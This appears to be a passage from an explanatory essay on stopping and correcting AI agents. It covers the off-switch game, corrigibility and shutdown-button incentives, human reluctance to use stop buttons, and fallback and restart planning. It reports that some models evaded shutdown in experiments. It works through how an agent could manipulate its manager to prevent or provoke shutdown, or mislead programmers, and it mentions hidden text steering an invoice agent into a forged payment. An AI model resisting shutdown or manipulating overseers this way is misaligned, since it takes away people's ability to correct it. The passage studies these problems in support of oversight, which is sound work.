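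Some effects of an agent's actions are easier to delay than to undo. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay before certain actions become final, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. During the delay, banks would hold transfers, deleted files would stay recoverable, and messages would stay unsent. Perez also wants institutions to keep copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them, and to test whether they can restore the records from those copies.

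### The off-switch game

External stops are enough for an agent that can't get around them. For more capable agents, researchers also want the agent to have a reason to accept being stopped. In experiments, some leading models have evaded shutdown to finish a task, though *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that clearer instructions sometimes removed the resistance entirely. Nobody knows how common such resistance would be in ordinary work.

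Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed when an agent would gain by leaving its off switch alone. The agent is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. It wants to do what is best for the human but is unsure what *U* is, while the human knows. The agent has three choices:

- **Act** without asking, which is worth E[*U*] on average.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
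- **Ask**, and let the human either allow the action or switch the agent off.

A rational human allows the action only if *U* is at least zero, so asking is worth the average of *U* or zero, whichever is larger in each case. This is never worse than the better of the other two choices:

*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

This is because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both the average of *U* and 0. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, asking is strictly better, because the human will stop the action only if it is bad.

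Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and 90% of actions are good. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Asking a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Real people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability *e* in either direction, refusing some good actions and allowing some bad ones, asking is worth

*0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e*

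which is more than 7 only if *e* is below about 18%. The limit falls quickly as the agent improves:

| Share of actions that are good | Value of acting without asking | Asking is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

The more reliable the agent, the better the overseer must be for deference to improve results, and few overseers are good enough. The programmers in the earlier experiment fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. An overseer who catches 39% of bad actions would improve on the 90% agent only if they wrongly refused fewer than 9% of its good actions, and on the 99% agent only if they wrongly refused fewer than 1%.

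Higher stakes change this result. If a bad action has a value of −2,000 instead of −20, acting without asking has an expected value of −10.1 even when 99% of actions are good, so an agent with no human to ask should do nothing. Asking is better than doing nothing as long as the human errs less than a third of the time, so even a mediocre overseer is worth consulting when bad actions are rare but very harmful.

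Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent shouldn't always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't just make an agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure of people's wishes to be useful. In the game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about *U*. An agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it could from that source and then decide for itself.

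A more basic limitation is that the agent must already be trying to serve the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an agent to do that as a difficult open problem. The agent also decides whether asking is worthwhile. If hidden text has convinced the invoice agent that a forged payment is 99.9% certain to be right, it will decide not to ask the manager, so the manager needs an agent that accepts correction even when it is certain.

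### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist. Such a system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least tells the programmers about them. It also preserves their ability to correct it, so any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

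Willingness to shut down is hard to build into a system that pursues a goal, because the designer has to decide how much to reward the system for shutting down. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the manager will press a button telling the invoice agent to shut down. The agent scores 10 for finishing its work and *c* for shutting down when the button is pressed. It can also manipulate the manager into pressing the button or leaving it alone, but the effort would lower its score for finished work to 9.

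- If *c* is 4, leaving the manager alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Preventing the press is worth 9, so the agent prevents it.
- If *c* is 15, leaving the manager alone is worth 12.5. Provoking the press is worth 15, so the agent might pay a forged invoice on purpose to get itself shut down.
- If *c* is exactly 10, the agent gains nothing by manipulating the manager either way.

Soares and colleagues explored this last idea, known as indifference. An indifferent agent has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, so indifference meets only part of the definition.

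Penalties for bad behaviour don't solve the problem either. If an agent has a reason to mislead its programmers, a penalty for "deception" gives it an incentive to look for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, when a sensible engineer would redesign the heating element. They also doubt that uncertainty about goals is enough. An agent with the goal of maximising people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drugs work best, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

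Later work partly explains why the problem is hard to solve. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button across a broad class of decision problems. Perez cites a related proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty for disobeying a shutdown command would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task to ensure that disobeying is never worthwhile. Designers would therefore have to rank the command above every other goal instead of giving it a score. These results rule out the simplest designs but leave others open.

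The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would try to do good work for however long it runs, but would not prefer to run longer, so it would have no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, unless the agent extends it to five. An ordinary agent extends the game to collect more coins. An agent trained in the spirit of Thornley's proposal extends it only half the time, however many extra coins are available. This is a real drawback, since useful work often takes longer, but it may be worth accepting for an agent that could do great harm.

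Thorstad also questions whether agents would resist as often as the theory suggests. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting on the pavement but drops it when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, because the request is a sign that something may be wrong. This is plausible for an agent that cares what people want, but less so for one that doesn't. Still, Thorstad is right that people who expect catastrophic resistance have to argue for that assumption.

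Other researchers hope to get corrigibility through training or by changing the agent's goal. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's view that training an agent to defer to people could make corrigibility stable, because a mostly corrigible system would help people correct its remaining faults. It is not yet known whether this would hold in situations unlike those in training. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method for converting any goal into one that allows updates. The method aims to make an agent shut down when asked, but knowing when to ask and avoiding harm from the shutdown still depend on the original goal.

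For now, the furniture maker can rely more on a bank to refuse a payment than on an agent to accept correction. Corrigibility is least proven in the agents where it matters most, those capable enough to get around outside controls.

### A stop that nobody can afford to use

People don't always use a stop that works. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man who had fallen. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. In July, when the same escalator trapped another rider, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Perez recounts both cases and cites an aviation study that found pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. One quick response doesn't prove that the campaign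 worked, but the escalator and aviation examples show that a button or a rule may not be enough to make people act.

An organisation has a further reason to hesitate before suspending its agent if essential work depends on it. In the earlier example, a suspension cost £120,000, so the manager had to be 40% sure of a £300,000 fraud to justify one. If the firm prepares a fallback that cuts that cost to £9,000, the manager can justify a suspension when the chance of fraud is only 3%.

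The fallback can cover only part of what the agent does. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service when AI stops, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Suppose 300 of the furniture maker's invoices fall due in a week, but only 40 can't wait. At 20 minutes each, those 40 take about 13 hours, which two clerks can manage in a day. The clerks need their own bank access and a list of verified account numbers that the agent can't edit.

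A plan like this may fail the first time anyone tries it. The firm can rehearse it before an emergency by suspending its agent for a day twice a year. It may discover that a clerk's password has expired, or that a sub-agent is still sending reminders to customers. Clerks also get practice at work they no longer do every day. Each rehearsal delays some payments, but the firm can choose a quiet day for it.

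The firm may also lose its agent without choosing to. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore full access to Fable 5 until 1 July. A furniture maker whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have had to use another model or have its clerks do the work for almost three weeks.

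Restarting an agent also needs a plan. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and other AI governance instruments and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require some developers to be able to shut their models down, but it sets no conditions for restarting them. The furniture maker can set its own conditions. Before the invoice agent restarts, someone should remove the forged invoice from its queue and the false account number from its memory, or it may pay the forger again.
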